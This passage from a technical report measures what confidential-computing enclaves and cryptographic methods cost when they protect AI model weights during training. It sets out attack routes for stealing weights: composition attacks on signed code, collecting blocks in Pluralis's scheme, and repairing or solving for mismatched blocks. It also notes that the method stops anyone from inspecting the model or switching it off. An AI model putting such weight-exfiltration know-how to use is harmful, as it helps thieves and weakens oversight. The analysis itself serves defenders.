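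The FP8 result is harder to reconcile with their account. FP8 stores numbers in eight bits, which should speed up the arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid argue that the exchanges stay the same size, so they take up more of a shorter step. But in their tests, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the bfloat16 step even without encryption. With *k* at 1.19, a slowdown of 1.24 would also require *c* to be about 1.3, but *c* cannot exceed 1 because the GPUs cannot wait for more than the whole step. Loss of bandwidth on large transfers is therefore not enough to explain this result. Many small messages might explain it, since encryption made those almost four times as slow.

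Slower kernel launches may also contribute. A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and the CPU starts each one with a separate command. In confidential mode the encrypted connection delays these commands, as it did in Pour Demain's audit test. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the launch time on one GPU from 3.45 µs to 15.7 µs, and that a launch took about 31 µs with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

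When a model generates text, each kernel does little work, so launching the kernels can take up most of the time. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per generated token, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded all the launches and replayed them with a single command, the ratio fell to 1.04.

Launch delays should matter less in training, where each kernel usually does much more work and the CPU can send commands ahead of time. If a step had 10,000 launches and the GPU waited for every one, an extra 12 µs per launch would add 0.12 seconds, less than 1% of the 13.95-second step. At the eight-GPU figure, the increase would be about 2%. FP8 training adds small kernels that compute scaling factors, so launch delays may explain part of its larger slowdown, but nobody has published a test of this.

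### A higher estimate from fine-tuning

Another set of measurements gives further reason to doubt that NVLink encryption causes the whole slowdown. For *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026), who work for Tinfoil, fine-tuned two open models on servers with eight GPUs. They report lost throughput (the amount of training per hour), which we need to convert to compare with step times. If throughput falls by 21%, a step takes 1/0.79 = 1.27 times as long.

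| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on H200s | All weights | 18.0% | 1.22 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B on B300s | All weights | 21.0% | 1.27 times |
| Gemma 4 31B on H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 1.48 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B on B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 1.42 times |

LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables instead. This saves arithmetic, but the CPU still has to send many of the same commands. Verma and Drean think this is why LoRA's relative overhead is higher.

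The H200 is a Hopper GPU, so its NVLink traffic was not encrypted, but full fine-tuning still took 22% longer. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took an extra 9 to 13 µs on the H200 and 10 to 15 µs on the B300. The similarity suggests that most of this fixed delay does not come from encrypting data on the link. Verma and Drean attribute it to NVIDIA's firmware, which has to prepare every exchange in confidential mode, but they could not inspect the firmware to confirm this.

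Confidential mode on Blackwell also stops NVLink switches from adding up gradients as the data pass through them. Adding them in the switches normally saves the GPUs work and traffic. Blackwell's design treats the switches as untrusted, so they receive only encrypted numbers, which they cannot add, and the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

The 11% to 13% is therefore more accurately called a floor for this hardware, firmware and layout. NVIDIA may be able to shorten the preparation, and a developer can choose a layout that sends less data over NVLink. When Asad and Grunseid ran a finished mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs instead of eight, the confidential overhead fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and four still delivered 94% of the output of eight. Training needs far more memory than inference, so a developer can't always use fewer GPUs.

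The gap between the two companies' results is hard to explain precisely. Verma and Drean used different models and training software, and ran each test once per mode. Their software may have been less well tuned for confidential mode. Both companies have a commercial interest in low figures, which makes Tinfoil's higher ones harder to dismiss. For now, 11% to 13% is best treated as an estimate of what a well-configured server can achieve, and 20% to 30% as what a developer might see with standard software.

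In 2026, NVIDIA published tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300 that showed throughput losses of 1% to 7.5%. The tests covered only inference, so they don't establish how much an enclave slows training.

### What changed between the H100 and B200 results

It is tempting to compare the 3.03-fold slowdown with the 1.13-fold one and credit Blackwell with the whole improvement. Too many other things changed for that:

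| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Up to eight, with tests based on the H100 | Eight B200s |
| Encryption between GPUs | The researchers' own software, running on the GPU's general cores | NVIDIA's circuits in NVLink |
| Largest model | 1.5 billion parameters | About 43 billion parameters |
| Layout | A complete model on every GPU | One model divided among eight GPUs |
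| Length of a normal step | Under a second in most tests | 2 to 14 seconds |
| Slowdown | 3.03 times for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs, after tuning | 1.11 to 1.13 times, without FP8 |

Hardware encryption almost certainly accounts for a large part of the improvement. The emulation used the same GPU cores that were meant to train the model, whereas the circuits in NVLink leave those cores free. But Lee and colleagues had already cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times without any new hardware, and their overhead for fully sharded training on two GPUs was only 21%. To separate the effects, someone would have to train the same model with the same layout on both systems.

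A customer with real H100s would also not see the 3.03, because Protected PCIe does not encrypt the traffic that took up most of the time in the emulation. The H200 fine-tuning result, with 22% longer steps, is probably a better guide to Hopper GPUs in that mode, though the customer has to accept unencrypted traffic between the GPUs.

NVIDIA's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption from one server to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for this system but gives no measurements. If that holds for training, a developer could split a much larger model among GPUs that exchange data only over encrypted NVLink.

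### The price of a 100-day run

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 B200 GPUs for 100 days at $3 per GPU-hour. Both the size of the run and the price are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The run uses 20,000 · 100 · 24 = 48 million GPU-hours and costs $144 million. If the developer wants to train on the same amount of text in confidential mode, the measured slowdowns would add the following:

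| Slowdown | Where it comes from | Extra days | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times | 43B mixture-of-experts model on B200s | 11 | $16 million |
| 1.13 times | 41B dense model on B200s, bfloat16 | 13 | $19 million |
| 1.24 times | 41B dense model on B200s, FP8 | 24 | $35 million |
| 1.27 times | Llama fine-tuning on B300s | 27 | $39 million |
| 3.03 times | GPT-2 XL with emulated encryption | 203 | $292 million |

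The cost of using an enclave grows in proportion to the cost of the training run. VentureBeat cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would soon make billion-dollar runs possible. An overhead of 11% to 13% would add $110 million to $130 million to a run of that size.

A developer that cannot accept the delay could instead rent 2,200 to 2,600 more GPUs and finish in about 100 days. That would cost roughly the same as the longer run if training sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, but somewhat more in practice, because larger clusters spend more time on communication and fail more often.

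All these sums extrapolate from a single server to a cluster of 2,500 servers. They leave out encrypted traffic between servers, the time to encrypt checkpoints, and the loss of profiling tools that engineers use to find slow code. They also assume the developer would have trained in bfloat16 anyway. Asad and Grunseid recommend that format for confidential training, so a developer whose training normally runs faster in FP8 might lose that speedup too.

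The delay may matter more to a leading developer than the money. Epoch AI estimates that the best closed models are four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and finishing 11 to 13 days later would use up roughly a tenth of that lead.

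## Post-training in enclaves with Silo, and what a frontier run would still need

All measurements of enclave training so far come from a single server or chip. One server is enough for some practical uses, such as Silo, which Workshop Labs and Tinfoil built to adapt large open-weight models inside enclaves for customers who want to keep their data private. Pretraining a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of servers, which means slower connections, more checkpoints and far more code changes.

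### Adapting Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs

Workshop Labs and Tinfoil worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that writes out its reasoning before answering. Verma and Drean list its post-training on Hopper GPUs among the jobs for which Tinfoil and its partners have measured the overhead of confidential computing.

Workshop Labs team member addiefoote8 described how the team built the training code on the forum Hacker News. The team started from PrimeRL, an open training program, added Kimi K2 Thinking to it and checked the results against Moonshot's own service. The first version processed 125 tokens a second. The team then placed different experts on different GPUs and made many smaller improvements, which raised the speed to 6,660 tokens a second on one server with eight H200s. At that speed, 20 million tokens of a customer's text take about 50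 minutes.

The eight H200s in one server have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, but ordinary training of a trillion-weight model needs 14 TB. A job on one server therefore has to use a method like LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The original weights take up about 0.5 TB at four bits each, so they fit.

A private job of this kind runs roughly as follows:

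1. The company that wrote the training program packs it into a container, a bundle of a program and the software it depends on. The container starts inside a confidential virtual machine. Tinfoil (2026) offers such machines with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs.
2. The customer checks the attestation and sends the training data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The program loads the base model, which needs no decryption key because anyone can download it, and creates the adapter's starting values.
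4. The program trains the adapter on the customer's data.
5. Before a checkpoint leaves the enclave, the program encrypts it with a key that the operator does not have. The checkpoint needs to contain only the adapter and its optimizer data.

Silo protects the customer's data and the adapted weights. The adapter's weights are created inside the enclave, so they have no pre-encryption window, provided the program encrypts every checkpoint. In that respect Silo does on a small scale what Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models. But Silo does not restrain the customer, who is free to copy the adapter anywhere. An agreement between states would have to restrain the party in the customer's position.

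Verma and Drean measured a 32% loss of throughput for LoRA on H200s. At that rate, the 50-minute job would take about 74 minutes. A larger model with well-tuned code could lose much less throughput. For a job this short, the customer may not care about the extra time.

At 6,660 tokens a second, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 70 years, so the developer has to spread the run over many servers, and the enclaves on those servers have to exchange data.

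### Traffic between servers

In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads data straight out of GPU memory and sends them to another server, whose card writes them into the memory of a GPU there. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it, because a network card outside the enclave must not read the GPU's protected memory. The data have to take a longer route:

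1. The GPU encrypts the data and places them in a bounce buffer in the server's main memory.
2. The CPU enclave decrypts them, encrypts them again for the journey and hands them to the network card.
3. The enclave on the second server decrypts them and encrypts them once more for its own GPU.
4. The second GPU fetches and decrypts them.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure this route from end to end, but they did measure the connection between CPU and GPU, which carried about 10 GB/s per GPU for large transfers. A single processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and it can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. More threads did not help, and with 16 the rate from CPU to GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. Small messages were slower than large transfers, at 1.86 GB/s for 64 KB.

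A network port of 400 Gb/s, a common size for one GPU, carries 50 GB/s. If the encrypted path carries 10 GB/s, exchanges between servers take five times as long. The formula from the single-server measurements, 1 + *c*(*k* − 1), then gives the following estimates for the 100-day, $144 million run on 20,000 GPUs, with *k* at 5:

| Share of a normal step spent waiting for other servers | Estimated slowdown | Extra days | Extra cost |
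|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 times | 8 | $12 million |
| 5% | 1.20 times | 20 | $29 million |
| 10% | 1.40 times | 40 | $58 million |
| 20% | 1.80 times | 80 | $115 million |

These figures leave out the 11% to 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured inside one server, and they could be too high or too low. Another test in the same study moved data from CPU to GPU at only 3.5 GB/s, which would put *k* at about 14. Verma and Drean reached 15 GB/s on a B300 by using ordinary memory instead of the "pinned" memory that programmers normally reserve for fast transfers. At that rate, *k* would be about 3.3. One core may also have to handle sending and receiving at once, which would lower the rate.

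The layout of the run matters at least as much. A trillion-parameter model might train on 1,024 GPUs, with eight copies of the model each split across 128 GPUs. Each GPU then holds gradients for 7.8 billion weights, or 15.6 GB at two bytes each. To average the gradients across copies with a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends about 27 GB, which takes 0.55 seconds at the port's full speed and 2.7 seconds on the encrypted path. The GPUs compute gradients during the backward pass, which is about two thirds of the arithmetic in a step. If a step lasts ten seconds, most of the 2.7-second transfer can overlap with the backward pass.

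Exchanges inside a layer are much harder to overlap with computation, so a developer would want to keep them within a server, on NVLink. Each server would handle a block of consecutive layers, and only the block's output would cross the network. This is difficult for mixture-of-experts models whose experts do not fit on eight GPUs.

Reinforcement learning puts less strain on the slow path when new weights are sent to the answering servers. Sending 2 TB of weights to a server with eight GPUs would take about 25 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU, compared with 5 seconds at full port speed. In a run like Prime Intellect's, where each step took about 25 minutes, the extra 20 seconds would be just over 1% of the step time. But the servers that adjust the weights still have to exchange gradients.

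### Encrypted checkpoints

Saving checkpoints in encrypted form is a smaller problem, because each GPU saves only its own part. For a full 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, each of 1,024 GPUs has to send about 14 GB, which takes 1.4 seconds at 10 GB/s. With a save every 11 minutes, the interval that suits a cluster with Meta's failure rate, the transfer would take about 0.2% of training time. At 3.5 GB/s, each save would take four seconds.

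The CPU enclave then has to encrypt the data again for storage. Each server holds about 110 GB, which a single core could encrypt in roughly eight seconds while training continues.

Restarts are more awkward than saves. After a failure, each enclave that restarts has to prove again what code it is running before it receives the checkpoint key. A full restart of this cluster would involve 128 servers and 1,024 GPUs, perhaps several times a day. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or startup time, so the delay is unknown. The entire run would also depend on the key server.

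Encryption alone does not prevent someone who controls the storage from substituting an older checkpoint, since the old file is genuine and the key still decrypts it. The enclaves need a protected record of which checkpoint is current. They also need a way to return to an earlier checkpoint deliberately, as the K2 Team did 40 times during pretraining.

### Whole racks, TDISP and other chips

Larger enclaves would reduce the traffic on the slow path. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation supports enclaves that span several servers, which Tinfoil (2026) considers particularly relevant for training. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have 288 GB of memory each, or about 20.7 TB together, so one rack could hold the 14 TB needed for a trillion-parameter model. A run on 20,000 GPUs would still need about 278 racks, and the gradients would have to travel between them.

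TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card to its protected area after checking the device's identity. The device can then read and write the enclave's memory directly over an encrypted link to the processor, without a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the enclave if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP.

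That support was not available on their system in June 2026. Verma and Drean, writing the same month, were still waiting for it in the Linux kernel and elsewhere. TDISP also covers only the connections inside a server, so the network card would have to encrypt data at 50 GB/s before it leaves the building, or even the rack.

Developers that train on chips from companies other than NVIDIA have fewer options. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that, at a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip itself and said that more demand might get it onto the company's plans. Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with this ability in the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024. The survey also found no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode in the public documentation for Amazon's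 Trainium. AMD's GPUs can join a CPU enclave through TDISP, but they have no enclave of their own, so their protection depends on the CPU and the link.

A developer that trains a model on several kinds of chip leaves the weights readable on any chip that lacks an enclave. Anthropic, for example, uses Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

### Training code has to be reviewed each time it changes

Even with faster hardware, someone would still have to review the code, because an attestation does not show that a program is safe. An inference server can run the same approved program for weeks. During a training run, engineers fix faults, try new layouts and adjust the procedure, so the code changes much more often and each change needs another review.

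Silo has the same problem in a milder form. Rudolf Laine of Workshop Labs praised Tinfoil's containers because they let the company "iterate quickly", but a customer who wants to rely on the attestation has to review each new version or trust someone who has.

Workshop Labs can at least experiment outside the enclave. Testing the changes that made its code 53 times faster required only a public model and some harmless text, so engineers could do it on an ordinary server and then put the finished version into the enclave. A frontier developer can test most of its code on small models too. But some faults appear only with the full model after months of training, and copying that model to an ordinary server would create the readable copy that the enclave was meant to prevent.

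At $3 per GPU-hour, 20,000 idle GPUs cost $60,000 an hour, so a fault that stops the run until reviewers approve a fix costs $1.4 million a day. Engineers would be under great pressure to approve their own fixes quickly, and a harmful change is most likely to get through when the review is hurried.

Reviewers could reduce the burden by checking most carefully the small part of the program that controls what leaves the enclave. That part would encrypt every checkpoint and limit all readable output to, say, 1,000 numbers per step. Over the K2 Team's 507,000 steps, that comes to about 2 GB at four bytes each, or 0.4% of a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model. The rest of the code could then change more freely, as long as it could not bypass the limit or obtain the checkpoint key. The same limit would not protect a small adapter like those Silo's customers train, because the whole adapter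 might fit into 2 GB.

Thiergart and colleagues are stricter in their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a group that works out how AI developers could protect themselves against the most capable states. They place every system that directly uses the weights inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines in a single building, which makes them much larger than a processor's enclave. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research take place there. Developers must test and sign all code before it runs, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft of the weights even if the other measures fail. AI models that carry out research experiments work outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider secure network.

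Signing programs one by one may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines several approved operations to get data out. For example, one approved program might copy a block of weights into a buffer for a calculation, and another might write that buffer to a log. Each program is harmless on its own. Current hardware cannot prevent such combinations.

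They see promise in two approaches. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's firmware attests the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs, without relying on the CPU. The second is to merge many operations into a few large GPU programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This requires nothing from the chipmaker, but it makes the code harder to write and presumably harder to change during a run.

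### Working without the usual tools

Engineers on a large run spend much of their time finding out why it is slow. They normally use a profiler, which records when each GPU program starts and how long it takes. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, disables its recording of GPU activity in confidential mode. The GPU's standard timers also become unreliable and can return negative durations. NVIDIA restricts both on purpose because precise timings and traces can reveal information about protected data.

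False timings affect software as well as people. Some programs time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest, so false timings may lead them to choose a slow one. Asad and Grunseid got around this by reading a different clock on the GPU. Tools that observe only the CPU's side still work, and a debug mode restores detailed timings, but it slows the job down.

A developer could keep a second cluster in normal mode and profile a model with random weights there. The arithmetic takes the same time whatever the weights are, so profiling there would reveal many slow programs, but would miss delays caused by encryption, which occur only in confidential mode.

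Faults in the learning itself are harder to study from outside the enclave. When the K2 Team's loss jumped near step 199,555, the cause lay in some combination of the current weights and the data, so a copy with random weights would not have reproduced the jump. Researchers would need approved tools inside the enclave that report, for instance, the average size of the gradients in each layer or the batch of text on which they first grew too large. Such summaries are small and reveal little about individual weights. They work better when researchers know what to look for than when they need to explore.

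Interpretability research depends even more on exploring. Researchers trace a pattern through the model's internal calculations, change something and look again, often using code they have just written. Under the SL5 draft, they could do this only inside a Weight Enclave and with signed code. An enclave could let them run approved operations and see limited results, much like RAND's restricted interfaces. It is unclear whether they could do good safety research that way, and a developer might reasonably fear that stronger protection against theft would make a dangerous model harder to understand.

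*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, also points to missing tools. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the paper ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The paper's list of barriers to using confidential computing includes the lack of monitoring tools and uncertainty about how to respond to a break-in without looking inside the enclave.

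Their July 2026 report found that current work on confidential computing focuses "primarily on inference", although training involves equally sensitive material, including checkpoints that represent months of computing. They list confidential fine-tuning and secure pretraining as projects for others to take up. Irregular sells security services to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from some of the recommendations. But the finding fits the published designs, nearly all of which start with a finished model.

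### What enclaves still cannot guarantee

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves, and a developer that owns its training cluster has exclusive physical access to the machines for months. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around both the processor cores and the GPU memory, where data is readable during calculation.

They also describe a gap in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The GPU depends on a CPU enclave to isolate its memory and verify the code it runs, so an attacker who breaks the CPU enclave may not need to attack the GPU. elsiejang1 notes that researchers have already demonstrated attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's CPU enclave technology. The survey also describes leaks in the H100's design. Some control messages between the CPU and GPU are unencrypted, and the timing of transfers could reveal information. An attacker might be able to recover a key from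 those timings, but is unlikely to recover a trillion weights.

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory, whatever the CPU does. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach them while a chip's architecture is still under discussion. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, predicts that on the default course AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

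The draft requires each Weight Enclave to fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media. A site that exchanged 2 TB of gradients with another site in every ten-second step would have to send about 17,000 TB a day. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which someone carries drives of gradients between the sites once a day.

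## Training without one complete readable copy

An enclave protects a complete set of weights by hiding it from the people who run the machine. Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, instead divides the weights so that no participant holds a complete set. A more general cryptographic approach lets machines calculate with numbers they cannot read. Neither approach needs an enclave, but each fails if one party controls all the machines or holds the decryption key.

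### Parts that stop fitting together

Pluralis wants strangers to pool their computers, train a model together and share the income from it. That will not work if a participant can keep a copy of the whole model, as the volunteers who helped train INTELLECT-2 could. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the model into consecutive blocks of layers. Each machine holds one block and exchanges intermediate results only with machines that hold the neighbouring blocks. Several machines hold each block, so training continues if one drops out.

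A dishonest participant could still collect all the blocks by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name, receiving a different block each time. To prevent this, the system regularly changes the blocks so that old ones don't work with new ones, while the model's answers stay the same.

For example, two participants might hold a model with two layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of weights *V*, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The second multiplies the result by *U*, the column (4, 1). For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives (1, 3) and the second gives 1 · 4 + 3 · 1 = 7.

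Now insert a random matrix *T* and its inverse *T*⁻¹ between the layers. They cancel, so for any input *x*

*xVU* = *xV*(*TT*⁻¹)*U* = *x*(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*)

The first participant replaces *V* with *VT*, the second replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and both are supposed to delete *T*. Suppose *T* is a quarter turn, which changes any pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The first layer then gives (−3, 1), and the second layer's weights become −1 and 4. The result is still 7, but only if both layers come from the same side of the change:

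| First layer copied | Second layer copied | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Before the change | 1 · 4 + 3 · 1 | 7 |
| After | After | (−3) · (−1) + 1 · 4 | 7 |
| Before | After | 1 · (−1) + 3 · 4 | 11 |
| After | Before | (−3) · 4 + 1 · 1 | −11 |

Real blocks also contain nonlinear functions, but these come between a block's first and last tables of weights, so *T* and *T*⁻¹ still meet at the boundary and cancel.

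A dishonest participant can keep *T* and use it to convert weights from one step to the next (a step is the period between two changes). They lack at least one of the matrices needed to convert weights across two or more changes, so new machines have to wait two steps before they receive a block.

### How many machines an attacker needs

Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, add each layer's input to its output. Long and colleagues put an extra matrix on the path that carries this input past the layer. The matrix depends on the changes at both ends of the block, so a thief needs copies of every block, all from within three consecutive training steps.

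Let *p* be the attacker's share of all machines, *R* the number of machines that hold each block, and *S* the number of blocks. If the system assigns machines at random in every step, the chance of getting all the blocks within three given steps is

[1 − (1 − *p*)³ᴿ]ˢ

This is tiny for small *p*, but a model in service for a year, with a change every 30 seconds, goes through about a million steps. With ten machines per block, the formula gives roughly these chances of at least one success in that year:

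| Attacker's share of the machines | Model in 10 blocks | Model in 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Under one in a billion | Practically zero |
| 1% | 78% | Practically zero |
| 3% | Practically certain | 8% |

Without the changes, even the attacker with 0.1% would almost certainly collect every block. With them, the attacker's chances depend heavily on the number of blocks, and an honest majority is not enough if there are only ten. The real chances should be lower than those in the table, because Long and colleagues would let each machine keep the same block for as long as it takes part.

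### Output quality and overhead

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two finished models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion. With 32-bit weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. They fixed this by storing a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applying each change to that copy and rounding the result for the GPU. Each participant then has another readable file to protect, though it holds only one block.

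The training experiments used GPT-2 in three sizes and 1.9 billion tokens of text, with a change every 0.5 million tokens. The final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training for all three sizes. This worked because *T* was always a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths. With matrices that also stretched the numbers by up to about 10%, the largest model's loss rose from 3.16 to 4.48.

The method does not work with Adam, the common optimizer described earlier. A change mixes the gradients of several weights, so the optimizer's running averages have to change too. The average gradient can be updated this way, but Adam also averages the squared gradients, and squaring removes their signs. Squares of 4 and 4 could come from gradients of 2 and 2, which add up to 4, or from 2 and −2, which add up to zero. Long and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer that doesn't need the squares.

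Changing the blocks every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. Running Llama with a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time and 10% to GPU memory. These figures are below the 11% to 13% measured for enclave training on one server, but they come from simulations on a single machine, so they leave out the delays a real run would have from sending intermediate results over the internet. Long and colleagues cite a public run from 2025 that divided a 7.5-billion-parameter model among participants on the internet, so the division itself seems practical at that size.

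### Attacks on mismatched blocks

An attacker with blocks from different times could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 with a mismatch at every layer. Before the extra training, the model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to that level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

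That is a good result against ordinary training, but a more targeted attack might take less compute. The attacker could keep the stolen weights fixed and train only the missing matrix at each boundary. For this model, each missing matrix has about four million numbers, compared with a billion weights in total.

The attacker could also calculate the missing matrix directly. If the same text passes through a boundary at two different times, the intermediate results differ only by that matrix, so with enough text the attacker could find it by solving a set of linear equations. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends data to machines at random, so the attacker is unlikely to see the same text twice. They also suggest checking the intermediate results for signs that a participant has inserted false ones.

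The argument from chance seems weaker for a deployed model. A participant can also be a customer and send the same 2,000 or so tokens repeatedly until they reach the right machine. The answers would pass a check for false results. Frequent repeats might expose the attacker, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### When someone can reach every block

The method assumes that no person or group can access all the blocks at about the same time. Participants who collude count as one attacker with their combined share of the machines. If together they hold every block in the same step, they can combine their copies into a working model, because all the matrices cancel.

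The same applies to a developer that owns the whole cluster. In the Solar Open run, each copy of the model was divided among 80 GPUs, but the training program could collect all the pieces to save a checkpoint. It could still have done so if the pieces had changed every 30 seconds. Those changes would only have hindered a thief who copied the pieces from a few servers one week and the rest a month later.

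Separate participants may not be enough either. If they all rent machines from one cloud company, that company can copy every block from memory in the same step. A backup service that stores all the blocks from one step also has the complete model.

An attacker with nine of ten matching blocks might not need the tenth, because they could keep the nine fixed and train a replacement. Long and colleagues mention attacks of this kind, but they measured only the repair of mismatched blocks.

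The method also makes oversight harder. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights for safety problems or switch the model off, and that someone could use the method to run a harmful service.

### Homomorphic encryption

In the usual arrangement for homomorphic encryption, described in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), the owner sends encrypted data to an untrusted party, which computes on it without the key and returns a result that only the owner can decrypt. For the weight update from the start of this report, the untrusted party's machine would add an encrypted −0.002 to an encrypted 0.500 and get an encrypted 0.498, without decrypting any of the three numbers. But each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted value. After about a dozen in a row, the machine has to refresh the value with a slow procedure called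 bootstrapping, or the owner will not be able to decrypt it correctly.

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the largest measured case from 2025 or 2026 of one server doing all the training on encrypted data. The server fine-tuned a language model with two layers, while the largest models have dozens. One training step on 16 short texts took 650.6 seconds on an H200 GPU, including 407 seconds of bootstrapping. This was eight times faster than an earlier method.

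The two layers have about 14 million weights, so a training step without encryption on 16 texts of 128 tokens needs roughly 170 billion operations, which should take a modern GPU a few milliseconds. Even if it took 20 milliseconds, the encrypted step would still be more than 30,000 times as long.

This result also does not show that the method can hide a whole model. The server could read the model's original weights, and only the customer's texts and the small set of newly trained weights were encrypted. Encrypting every weight would take more computation, because the server would have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other throughout. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a very small network under encryption to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes, and the accuracy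 was 90.35%, almost the same as without encryption.

In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature even for inference, and newer results give little reason to revise that judgement. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that processing one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on an A100-class GPU.

### Multi-party computation

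In secure multi-party computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking share of every number. To hide a weight of 0.5, stored as 500 thousandths, one party might hold 8,312 and the other −7,812. To subtract 2 thousandths, they split −2 into 40 and −42, and each adds its share. They now hold 8,352 and −7,854, which add up to 498, and neither has seen the weight. Multiplication is harder because the parties must exchange masked numbers for every product of two secrets. Functions such as the softmax in a transformer need many such exchanges, so network traffic becomes a large part of the overhead.

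In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. Two servers with one A100 each trained a LoRA adapter of about 131,000 weights on 32 film-review sentences. The 150 steps took 2.5 hours, and each server sent and received 3.9 TB. On a slower connection, like one between two cities, the same job would take almost 28 hours. Without protection, an A100 would probably finish these steps in under a minute, at least 150 times faster than the two servers did.

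The original weights were public here too. Training all of RoBERTa-large's weights this way took 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB per party, according to figures Xie and colleagues take from *SecP-Tuning* (2025). This appears to be the largest training result of its kind from these two years. Even a 100-fold slowdown would stretch a 100-day frontier run to 27 years.

Xie and colleagues also show why the parties have to hide intermediate results as well as weights. Some earlier methods let the data owner see the numbers that the model computes from each text. An attacker with those numbers for 32 texts could build a copy of the adapter that matched the original's answer in 99.2% of tests. An adapter is far smaller than a full model, so this does not mean that a participant in Pluralis's system could do the same.

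The two parties must not collude, since they could add their shares to recover the weights. Xie and colleagues also rely on a third party to supply random numbers for the multiplications, and it must not collude with either of the other two. At the end, the servers reveal the finished adapter to its owner. To keep the weights hidden from everyone, the parties would have to skip that step and either run the model on shares as well or hand the shares to an enclave.

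### Whom each method stops

The protection depends on who holds the blocks, the key or the shares:

| Party | Changing blocks | Homomorphic encryption with all weights encrypted | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Stopped, unless they reach every block within three steps | Stopped, unless they get the key | Stopped, unless they break into every party's machines |
| Cloud operator | Stopped only if participants use different operators | Stopped | Stopped only if the parties use different operators |
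| Insider | Stopped if they work for one participant and cannot reach the others' machines | Stopped, unless they can use the key | Stopped if they can reach only one party's shares |
| Developer bound by an agreement | Stopped only if others hold blocks that it cannot copy or cheaply replace | Stopped only if it cannot decrypt alone | Stopped only if an independent party keeps its shares secret |

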